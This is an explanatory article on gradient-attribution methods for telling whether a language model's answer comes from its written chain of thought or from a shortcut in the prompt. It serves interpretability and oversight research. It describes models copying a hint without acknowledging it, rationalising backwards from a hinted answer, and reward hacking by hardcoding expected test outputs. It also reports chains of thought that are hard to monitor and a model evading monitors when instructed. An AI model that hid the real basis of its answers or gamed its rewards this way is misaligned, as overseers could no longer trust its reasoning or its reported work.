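# Using gradient attribution to tell shortcuts from reasoning in language models' answers

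## What separates a shortcut from reasoning in a model's answer?

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This tends to improve answers to hard problems, and developers also monitor the text for signs of misbehavior. Such monitoring is useful only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A model can take its answer from a shortcut, a cue that yields the expected or rewarded answer without the intended work, and write plausible steps around it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes a way to tell shortcuts from reasoning that does not depend on whether the text mentions the shortcut. It measures how sensitive the answer is to each piece of the prompt and each piece of the reasoning, and compares the totals.

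Suppose a prompt contains the question "What is 84 × 3 ÷ 7?" and the sentence "A Stanford professor guessed 42." The right answer is 36. A model might multiply 84 by 3, write down 252, divide by 7 and answer 36. It might write a few general remarks about multiplication and division and then answer 42 without mentioning the professor. Or it might write that a Stanford professor is probably right and answer 42 for that reason.

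Jia and colleagues trained a small model on questions of this kind. Researchers call the planted suggestion a hint, whether it is right or wrong, and here it was right with probability 0.75. The model earned a reward for each correct number, so a model that copied every guess would earn about three quarters of the reward without doing any arithmetic. An answer of 42 suggests copying, since calculation is unlikely to produce that number. But when the professor guesses 36, calculating and copying give the same answer, so the answer alone cannot show which one the model did.

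### How the prompt reaches the answer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it learned for that token during training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list of numbers, called its hidden state. The hidden state at "252" can come to hold more than the number, such as the information that a division by 7 is still to come. This extra information arrives through attention, an operation that adds to each position a weighted mixture of the information at earlier positions. In these models, attention can't use later text. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

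Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. When the model produces A, attention gives it access to all of P and all of C, so information has two ways to get there:

- **P → C → A**, the mediated path: the prompt shapes the text of the chain of thought, and that text shapes the answer.
- **P → A**, the direct path: the prompt shapes the answer without passing through the text of the chain of thought.

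The architecture doesn't block the direct path. When the model answers, the "42" in the professor's sentence is as available to it as the "252" in the working, and it can use both in a single answer.

These definitions refer to the text of the reasoning, not the hidden states at its tokens. Those hidden states can carry information about the professor's guess that a reader couldn't find in the words, and that information can affect the answer. This effect belongs to the direct path even though it passes through the reasoning tokens, because changing the guess in the prompt could still change the answer if every word of the reasoning stayed the same.

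To measure sensitivity, one needs a number for the answer and a way to see what moves it. The number is the loss, which is high when the model gave the answer a low probability. For an answer with probability p the loss is −log p, which comes to about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient then describes how the loss responds to small changes. If e is a token's embedding and δ a tiny change to it,

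loss(e + δ) ≈ loss(e) + gradient · δ

where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Standard software computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass through the network. Each token's gradient is itself a list of numbers, and its length (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives the token a single score. A high score means that some small nudge to this token would move the answer's loss a lot.

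Ideally, the scores should be high at "42" in the prompt if the model copied the guess, and high on the reasoning if it calculated the answer. Jia and colleagues sum the scores over the prompt and over the reasoning, then divide each sum by the total. However, the gradient describes only the effect of a small change, which can differ from the effect of replacing 42 with 57.

### The route of an answer and the soundness of its reasoning

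People often conflate whether the model reached its answer through the written reasoning with whether that reasoning correctly solved the task. The professor example shows that either can be true without the other.

| What the model does | Answer | Path | Solves the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 252, then 36, and answers from these steps | 36 | mediated | yes |
| Writes that it trusts the professor, and answers from that sentence | 42 | mediated | no |
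| Writes general remarks and copies the guess from the prompt | 42 | direct | no |
| Works out the sum in its hidden states, whatever it writes | 36 | direct | yes |

The model that openly trusts the professor has an honest chain of thought with no arithmetic in it. Jia and colleagues count this as faithful. As an outside standard for their measures, they had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence on the answer. That makes sense for oversight, because a reader who sees the professor's name can discount the answer, but acknowledging the hint does not make 42 correct.

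Jia and colleagues' experiment with computer code has the same structure and higher stakes. A model received a faulty program with some visible tests, and was rewarded when its revised program passed them. It learned to hardcode a table of the expected outputs instead of repairing the program. This is reward hacking, which means earning a training reward through a flaw in the scoring. Some of their modified training procedures led the model to write the table into its chain of thought, where an overseer can find it. This made the reasoning more faithful, but the model still used the shortcut and its programs still failed hidden tests.

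A capable model may calculate 84 × 3 ÷ 7 without written steps, in which case the direct path carries real arithmetic, as in the bottom row of the table. The blog post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* cites an experiment by Gao (2023) in which some GPT models still answered arithmetic word problems correctly after a number in one of the intermediate steps was changed by up to three. The correct answer cannot have come from the altered step, so it most likely came from the question.

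Another case does not fit the table well. Suppose the model writes "84 × 3 = 294", then "294 ÷ 7 = 42", and answers 42 without mentioning the professor. The multiplication is wrong, though the division is right. Because 294 is exactly 42 × 7, the model may have started from the guess and worked back to 294, rather than made a slip in the multiplication.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a fairly complex problem with an expected solution and asked it to double-check. The chain of thought defended an incorrect solution, and a graph of the model's internal steps showed that it worked backwards from the suggested solution instead of trying to solve the problem. A hint may not always leave such a clear trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises two other possibilities. The model may take steps so illogical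 that it would reject them at once if it had not seen the hint, or the hint may cause a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly without being stated.

In all these cases, the hint affects the answer through the written reasoning, which doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked for this effect in three small models. They told each model that a Stanford professor favoured a different option from the one it had chosen without the hint, and kept the cases in which the answer switched and the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then placed that reasoning under the original question, with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer still shifted significantly for every model and dataset, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's effect. How much it carried is less certain, because their automatic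 judge caught only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found, and some of the reasoning they kept may have mentioned the hint.

How we classify the 294 case depends on the standard we use. Jia and colleagues require that a faithful chain of thought determine the answer, that the prompt add almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known, and that the answer change when the reasoning does. Reasoning that goes from 294 to 42 could meet all three conditions, but it would fail a standard that requires the model to mention the hint openly. Researchers disagree about which standard is better. The blog post on post hoc reasoning describes a more general version of this problem, which it credits to the writer nostalgebraist: the scheme question → reasoning → answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The 294 case shows why it is not sufficient. It is not necessary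 because a model could do the sum internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so, even if the answer never depended on that account.

### Why reading the chain of thought is not enough

Verbalisation, the term researchers use for a model openly mentioning a hint that changed its answer, is inconsistent. If it were reliable, an overseer could simply read the reasoning and would have little need for gradients. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) inserted six kinds of hint into 498 multiple-choice questions and put them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Among the answers that a hint had changed, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, the kind closest to the professor's guess, it was 53.9%. These figures are somewhat uncertain,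 since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates that spread over 12.9 percentage points. Even if the lowest rate rose by that much, nearly half of that model's changed answers would still not acknowledge the hint.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used thyroid diagnoses to test whether a model puts everything important into its written reasoning when the task is too hard to answer otherwise. They included only cases in which Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. Then they deleted one item at a time from the patient's record and sampled the answers again.

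Among patients for whom the deletion made a clear difference, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either to justify the diagnosis.

Part of the explanation could be that a model can need written reasoning to reach an answer without needing it for every factor in that answer. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but could then take the patient's age into account in a single step without writing it down. However, they found little sign that sex or the thyroxine entry was added this late. When they inserted the item only at the point where the model had settled on its diagnosis, and held the earlier reasoning fixed, the effect was about 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for thyroxine.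 Most of the influence had evidently entered during the reasoning, even though the text did not show it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a factor will become visible in the text once a model has to devote many consecutive steps to it, but they have not tested this.

Newer models may not be easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests that instructed it to do so.

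A network may still contain information that its written answer leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied models that switch to a hinted option and then justify it without acknowledging the hint. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take hidden states as input, and found that these could predict such reasoning before the model had written any of it. Unlike a probe, which must be trained on labelled examples of the behaviour, a gradient requires only the model's weights and one backward pass. This is much of its appeal as a test for shortcuts that nobody has anticipated.

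## How is an answer's gradient divided between prompt and reasoning?

The calculation begins after the model has finished writing. It takes the whole text, which in the arithmetic example means the question, the professor's guess, the reasoning and the answer, and leaves every token as it is. Jia and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Run the model once over the fixed text. This gives the probability of each answer token given everything before it, with attention working as usual.
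2. Add up −log p over the answer tokens only. The result is the answer's loss, L. Prompt and reasoning tokens add nothing to it, however unlikely they were.
3. Backpropagate, which means applying the chain rule from the loss back through every layer to the embeddings. Each token t now has a gradient, ∂L/∂eₜ.
4. Take the length of that gradient (its L2 norm) as the token's score, gₜ.
5. Combine the scores into two shares, where P, C and A again stand for the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer:

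prompt share = (sum of gₜ over P) / (sum of gₜ over P, C and A)

reasoning share = (sum of gₜ over C) / (sum of gₜ over P, C and A)

Jia and colleagues call the prompt share Grad-DE, for direct effect, and take a high value as a sign of shortcut use. They call the reasoning share Grad-Nec, for necessity, and take a high value as a sign that the answer depends on the reasoning. Each position in the text has its own score, so if "42" appears in both the prompt and the reasoning, the two occurrences count toward different shares.

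Suppose the prompt and the reasoning have three tokens each, and the answer has two, "4" and "2". The scores might be these:

| Part of the text | Token scores | Sum | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.02, 0.03, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chain of thought | 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.20, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The prompt share is 0.30 and the reasoning share is 0.50. They don't add up to 1 because the answer's "4" holds the remaining 0.20. The model reads the "4" before it predicts the "2", so a small change to the "4" changes the loss. The final token always scores zero because the loss contains nothing that comes after it. The two shares therefore add up to 1 when the answer is a single token. When the answer is a whole program, as in the code-repair experiment, its tokens could hold much of the total, and then a low prompt share would not imply a high reasoning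 share.

Backpropagation does not pass through the model's choice of words. The professor's guess may have changed what the model wrote in its reasoning, but the gradient at the guess leaves this out because the text stays fixed during the calculation. The gradient therefore covers only the direct path from the guess to the answer.

### How the model's confidence affects the shares

The gradient of a loss shrinks as the model becomes more certain, but for a one-token answer this shrinkage cancels out when the prompt's gradient is compared with the reasoning's. Otherwise, it could make a test for shortcuts useless, since a model that has learned to copy a hint is often very certain of its answer.

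Take an answer with two options, "42" and "36". The model gives each option a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. Let m be the logit of "42" minus the logit of "36". If the model answers 42, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss = −log p = log(1 + e^(−m))

The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −(1 − p). By the chain rule, every earlier token t then has

∂loss/∂eₜ = −(1 − p) · ∂m/∂eₜ

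gₜ = (1 − p) · (length of ∂m/∂eₜ)

At p = 0.9 the factor 1 − p is 0.1, and at p = 0.999 it is 0.001. The raw scores can thus fall a hundredfold without any change in how strongly each token affects m. But the factor is the same for every token, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a share and drops out. If all the scores in the table above were a hundred times smaller, the prompt share would be 0.003 / 0.010, which is still 0.30. (When p is extremely close to 1, rounding errors may start to matter.)

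A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021), a paper on text generation, gives the loss's derivative with respect to each logit as p − 1 for the correct token and the token's own probability for any other. Those other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the same factor, 1 − p, can be taken out. This leaves the gradient of the gap between the answer's logit and the average of all the other logits, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. The factor still cancels for any one-token answer, but the share now also depends on which other tokens the model assigns high probability.

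In a longer answer it doesn't cancel. Each answer token k has its own probability pₖ and its own gap mₖ, and the gradients add up before anyone takes their length:

∂L/∂eₜ = −Σₖ (1 − pₖ) · ∂mₖ/∂eₜ

Suppose the model gave "4" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.99. The professor's guess affects only the gap for "4", the last reasoning token affects only the gap for "2", and each effect has a gradient of length 1. The guess then scores 0.40 and the reasoning token 0.01, so the prompt gets 98% of the gradient, leaving aside the answer's own tokens. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would get 2%. The prompt and the reasoning influence the gaps equally in both cases, and only the model's certainty about each digit differs.

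Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found the same imbalance in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own rewarded answers. Using the logit derivatives above, they proved that the length of a single token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p, as long as no layer shrinks or stretches small changes beyond fixed limits. In a vocabulary of N tokens, the gradient at the logits is shortest, at (1 − p)·√(N/(N − 1)), when the alternatives are all equally likely, and longest, at (1 − p)·√2, when one alternative has all the remaining probability. Each layer below multiplies these limits by its own, so over dozens of layers they could end up far apart. But when Yang and colleagues measured the gradients on the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, the lengths were roughly proportional to 1 − p. The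 proof does not cover how the gradient divides among earlier tokens.

This emphasis on uncertain tokens can be useful or a flaw, depending on what the model is uncertain about. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are nearly certain once the model has begun writing it, so they get little weight. If the model gives similar probabilities to starting a table of expected outputs and starting a real repair, the token that determines which one it writes gets a large weight, as a test for reward hacking needs. But a token also gets a large weight when the model is just as uncertain about a variable's name, or when it picks an unlikely word by chance.

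### Other ways to score a token

The L2 norm is one of several possible scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The choice of norm can change a token's share of the total. If two tokens have gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0), both L2 norms are 5, so each token gets half. Their L1 norms are 7 and 5, so the first token gets 58%.

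Either norm measures how much the loss could change if the token's embedding were nudged slightly in the worst direction, which may be unrelated to the embedding itself. Gradient × input instead multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the results. A token with embedding (2, 0) and gradient (0, 3) has a gradient norm of 3 but a gradient × input of zero.

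Gradient × input can also be negative, so it can distinguish tokens that support an answer from tokens that oppose it. Signed scores make shares harder to define, though. Two reasoning tokens with scores of +0.4 and −0.4 sum to zero, as if the reasoning didn't matter, and a share built from signed scores can be negative or exceed 1. Absolute values avoid both problems but lose the distinction between support and opposition.

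Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with an average over many. The method starts from an uninformative baseline e′, moves toward the real embedding e in J small steps, and takes the gradient at each step:

score = (e − e′) · (1/J) Σⱼ gradient at e′ + (j/J)(e − e′)

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) use this method in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* to find the parts of a chain of thought that matter most for the correct answer. Their baseline is the embedding of the padding token, a filler that normally carries no content. They sum absolute values because, in their view, an early attempt at a wrong approach may lower the probability of the correct answer and still be a necessary step towards it.

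A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measures the effect of replacing tokens instead of nudging them slightly. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with selected prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. In the backward pass, it replaces each derivative with the change in output between the two runs divided by the change in input. For example, if a function is a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts a change of 12. The real change is 8, and the slope between the two points, 8 / 2 = 4, reproduces it exactly. When two inputs to a multiplication change at once, as happens in attention, the method splits the joint part of the change equally between them. The token scores then add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability.

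Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B with a test that deletes tokens according to their scores. Their method did best on 10 of 13 tasks, but an earlier method, FlashTrace, beat it on all three tasks that required looking up several keys at once. Their method scores prompt tokens while the response stays fixed, so it doesn't yield a reasoning share. If it were applied to the answer alone, it would divide the effect of masking the prompt among the prompt tokens while the reasoning stays in place, which is close to what the prompt share is meant to measure. In these tests, however, the response they scored included the reasoning.

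### Loss, length and template tokens

A second choice is which quantity to differentiate. The loss compares the answer with every other token in the vocabulary, most of which were never plausible. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate the problem using the sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary scores usually put the most weight on the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not why that verb is "barking". Yin and Neubig therefore differentiate the logit of the predicted token minus the logit of one chosen alternative. This method attributes "barking" to "dog" when the alternative is "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

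In the arithmetic example, one could use the logit difference between 42 and 36, which would remove much of the evidence that only indicates the answer is a number. Loss and logit difference give the same share when there are only two possible answers, as the derivation above shows, but they can differ with a full vocabulary.

Yin and Neubig tested their idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The word "teenagers" decides which one is grammatical, so a good score should be high on it. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores matched the deciding words better overall, while ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This is encouraging for long reasoning, where the prompt may lie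 thousands of tokens before the answer, although grammar within a short sentence is a much simpler case than a shortcut in a maths problem. The gradient norm ranked the deciding words lower than gradient × input and erasure did, which was one reason Yin and Neubig left it out of their study with human readers.

A contrastive score also requires an alternative to compare with. Choosing one is easy when the hint and the correct answer are both known. In code repair, the alternative to a table of outputs would be an entire working program, and many different programs would work.

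The next choice is whether to sum or average the scores in each segment. In the worked example, the prompt scores average 0.10 per token and the reasoning scores 0.17. If the reasoning had 30 tokens with the same total of 0.50, the two shares would stay at 0.30 and 0.50, but the reasoning average would fall to 0.017, well below the prompt's. Sums favour the longer text, even if most of its tokens barely matter. Averages can understate a long text's influence, because irrelevant words in a long prompt dilute the score of a single decisive "42". Wang and colleagues compromise by dividing each segment's sum by the square root of its number of tokens.

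Finally, some tokens belong clearly to neither the prompt nor the reasoning. Chat models surround their text with template tokens, which mark for instance where the user's message ends or where the reasoning stops, and many answers begin with stock words such as "The answer is". Suppose the marker that closes the reasoning has a score of 0.10, on top of the scores in the worked example:

| Where the marker counts | Prompt share | Reasoning share |
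|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Chain of thought | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Nowhere | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Jia and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how to classify such tokens. This matters most for those just before the answer, where ordinary scores tend to be highest. Two sets of shares are comparable only if the researchers made all of these choices the same way.

### What the calculation costs

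The gradient norm is cheap. One backward pass is enough, however long the answer is, because the loss is a single number. The backward pass does need memory for the intermediate results of the whole text, which can be considerable for long reasoning. The alternatives cost more:

| Token score | Passes through the network | Separates support from opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | no |
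| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes |
| Integrated gradients, J steps | J forward, J backward | yes |
| Slopes between two runs | 2 forward, 1 backward | yes |
| Erasing each of N tokens in turn | N + 1 forward | yes |

Erasure directly measures the effect of removing a token, but as Yin and Neubig point out, it requires running the model on every altered input. For a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens, that means thousands of runs.

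Gradients also take more compute if one keeps the answer tokens separate, for example to stop the uncertain ones from dominating, because each answer token then needs its own backward pass. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan et al., 2026) introduces FlashTrace, a method for explaining many output tokens at once, and reports that it runs more than 130 times faster than existing methods.

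Computing gradients requires a model's weights, so only the developer can do it for a model whose weights aren't public. As a substitute, Jia and colleagues suggest giving the text to an open-weight reference model and comparing its answer probabilities with and without the prompt. This measures what the reference model can infer from the reasoning, but the original model may have used the reasoning differently.

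### From Wu and colleagues to the current methods

Researchers applied gradient scores to chains of thought well before anyone proposed using the scores to test for shortcuts. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied why it helps to have a model write out its steps. They expected a model that reasons before answering to be more sensitive to the important words in the question, such as the numbers in a maths problem.

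Wu and colleagues tested three open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). The questions came from four sets of 50: film reviews to classify as positive or negative, puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after some flips, school maths problems and common-sense questions. Each model saw eight solved examples before the question. In one version the examples gave only the answer, and in the other they gave a short explanation first. The researchers marked the relevant words in each question by hand and scored them with the L1 norm and gradient × input, each in its ordinary and contrastive forms. They computed these scores only for the first token of the answer itself, treating words such as "the answer is" as part of the preceding text. This avoids the problem of uneven confidence across a longer answer but ignores everything after the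 first token.

With a chain of thought, the relevant words scored lower on all four sets of questions and with all four methods, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the scores are diluted because the model has to spread its attention over more text. They say they differentiated the answer token's logit, so the gradient has no factor of 1 − p through which higher confidence alone could lower the scores. Dilution is plausible, because the attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so more text leaves less for each token on average. But gradients don't have to add up to a fixed total, so more text doesn't necessarily lower them.

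The scores were also steadier with a chain of thought. When Wu and colleagues reworded the coin and maths questions without changing their meaning, the relevant words' scores changed less than they did without one, except for GPT-Neo on the coin puzzles. The scores also spread less when they ran five questions from each set 20 times with random variation in the output. Part of this may follow from the lower scores, since halving a set of numbers also halves its spread. Showing that the model's use of the question had become more stable would require comparing the spread relative to the size of the scores.

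These models were also poor at reasoning. GPT-J solved one of the 50 maths problems without a chain of thought and two with it, so there was hardly any successful calculation to detect in the gradients. Its accuracy clearly improved only on the film reviews, from 25 correct answers to 32. Wu and colleagues show the scores for one of these reviews. Without a chain of thought, the tokens just before the answer had the highest scores. With one, earlier tokens gained in relative importance, and "positively", a word from the model's own explanation, stood out under the L1 norm. A reasoning share should reflect this kind of pattern, but this is a single example, and Wu and colleagues did not compare totals for the prompt and the reasoning.

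Later researchers have mostly used such scores to find the important parts of much longer chains of thought. Wang and colleagues analysed solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained to reason at length, and found that 30–40% of the segments accounted for about 80% of the total score in both correct and incorrect solutions. They classed segments as important if they had high scores and a mixture of positive and negative tokens. To test this classification, they added the segments one at a time and sampled 32 answers after each. The important segments raised the chance of a correct answer more than the others did. Training models only on the important segments improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened the output by up to 18%, compared with training on the full text.

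*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines attention and gradients into maps of how much each step depends on each earlier one. In several models, the early layers relied mostly on the current step and barely used what came before it. In the later layers, the final summary depended increasingly on itself and the last few steps. A reasoning share can't show this, because it adds all the steps together. The share could be high even if the answer depended only on a closing sentence that restates the result.

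The share of the answer's gradient that falls on the reasoning also doesn't show where the reasoning came from. In the example where the model writes "84 × 3 = 294" and arrives at the professor's guess of 42, most of the gradient could fall on the reasoning even if 294 came from that guess. FlashTrace can trace the important reasoning tokens back to the text that influenced them, and Pan and colleagues found that even one such extra step made the attributions more faithful. In principle, this could link the 294 to the professor's guess.

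## Can gradient scores find a shortcut that is known to be there?

To check whether a score picks out the tokens a model used, we need to know which tokens those were, and for ordinary text nobody does. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and the director's name gets the highest score. The score may be wrong, or the classifier may have learned to associate that director with negative reviews. A reader can't conclude that the score is wrong just because it seems implausible, since models often use cues that no person would.

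Researchers often test attribution scores by masking tokens according to their scores and measuring how much the prediction changes, but this can mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines a version in which each token's score sets the probability of keeping it. A method with higher scores on average then keeps more of the text, which can make it look better than it is. Planting a shortcut gives a firmer standard. Researchers add a cue to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and then check whether the cue receives high scores.

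### Planting a shortcut in a text classifier

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol for models that sort texts into two classes. They used sentences from film reviews (the SST2 dataset, about 20 tokens per text), whole film reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They then added marker tokens, written #0 and #1, that occurred nowhere in the original data:

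1. Copy a random text, insert the markers at random positions, and set the label to whatever the markers dictate, regardless of what the text says.
2. Add such examples until the dataset is 20% larger, and train a model on the mixture. Train a second model of the same kind on the original data only.
3. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
4. Score every token in these texts and check whether the markers come out on top.

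The third step provides the ground truth. Every model trained on a mixture got at least 99.7% of the synthetic texts right, while the models that had never seen the markers got 50%, the same as guessing. The rest of the text therefore didn't help predict these labels, so the models trained on a mixture must have used the markers. They had also learned the real task, since their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

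Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the marker determines the label only if another special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-token types, they also put single special tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative by itself. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of tokens. Earlier researchers found that sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little without the words after it.

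### What the scores found in BERT and in LSTMs

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the fraction of the shortcut's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. For a single-token shortcut, this is how often that token ranks first. For a two-token shortcut, they looked at the top two places, so a method that always finds one token and misses the other has a precision of 0.5. Ranking tokens by random scores never gave a precision above 0.1.

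They tested two kinds of model. BERT is a transformer, like today's language models, and has about 110 million parameters. Their LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, had about 5 million. Each cell below gives the precision on film-review sentences, whole film reviews and Wikipedia comments, in that order.

| Model and score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
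|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
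| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |

(LIME masks random subsets of the tokens, here 3,000 times, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The integrated gradients start from BERT's mask token and take 1,000 steps.)

On BERT, the gradient norm reached 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations, and its lowest result was 0.87. Gradient × input, which uses the same gradient, never got above 0.59. On the LSTM, gradient × input did better on most combinations, and the norm often fell to about 0.5, usually because it ranked one of the two tokens high and the other far down. For ordered pairs in whole film reviews, it took about the top 50 places in the LSTM's ranking to include both markers, compared with the top two for BERT.

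The method for turning the gradient into a single number also mattered. Some earlier researchers had averaged the gradient's entries, positive and negative together. On BERT, this gave a precision between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because large entries of opposite sign cancel. The L1 and L2 norms performed equally well on BERT.

Bastings and colleagues differentiated the logit or the probability of the predicted class, whereas Jia and colleagues differentiate the loss. This difference doesn't change how the gradient norm ranks tokens, because with two classes, as with the one-token answers discussed earlier, it only multiplies every token's score by the same factor. It can change the ranking from integrated gradients, because the factor depends on the probability, which changes at each step between the baseline and the real text. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients was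 the only gradient method whose results depended noticeably on whether they used the logit or the probability.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm worked on BERT and not on the other network because BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Current language models also have residual connections, which gives some reason to expect the norm to work on them. But this explanation is a hypothesis, and each result came from a single training run.

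### From a ranking to a share

These results supported the norm when many researchers dismissed it as too simple, and Jia and colleagues later chose it as their score. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and it assigns a label without writing anything. Its only path from text to label is direct, so the test could not show whether the norm distinguishes a direct path from one that goes through text the model writes.

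A ranking is also a less demanding test of the scores than a share. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, and the professor's "42" scores 1.00 while each of the others scores 0.02. The prompt is followed by 500 reasoning tokens, which also score 0.02 each, and a one-token answer. The hint ranks first by a factor of 50, which would count as perfect precision. But the prompt's total is 1.98 and the reasoning's is 10.00, so the prompt share is only 0.17. A share is less demanding in one respect. If the highest score falls on "professor" instead of "42", the ranking is wrong but the prompt share doesn't change, because both words are in the prompt.

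The planted shortcuts were also unusually clean, because the markers were always right when the rule applied and had no other meaning that could compete with it. Relying on a professor's guess alone works less well when the professor is right only three times out of four, and the same model may use the guess for one question and calculate for the next.

### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Bastings and colleagues scored only models that used the markers. If the markers would also score highly in a model that ignores them, a high score is poor evidence of a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image classifiers. Their models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, assessed X-rays of knees, or recognised breeds of dog. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training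 images of one class by adding a hospital's text tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background.

They then checked each model by adding the signal to images that it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these moved to the class with the planted signal, they counted the model as reliant on the shortcut. If fewer than 10% moved, for every signal and every class, they counted it as normal. For both kinds of model they computed maps showing how much each part of an image mattered, and compared them using a similarity index. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for plain gradients and the hospital tag:

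| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Both models on the same tagged image | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Both models on the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The gradients highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but also in models that did not. For dog breeds, the normal model's map matched the tag better than the reliant model's did. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that the wrong model relied on it. Integrated gradients and two other variants had the same problem, and none of the four methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

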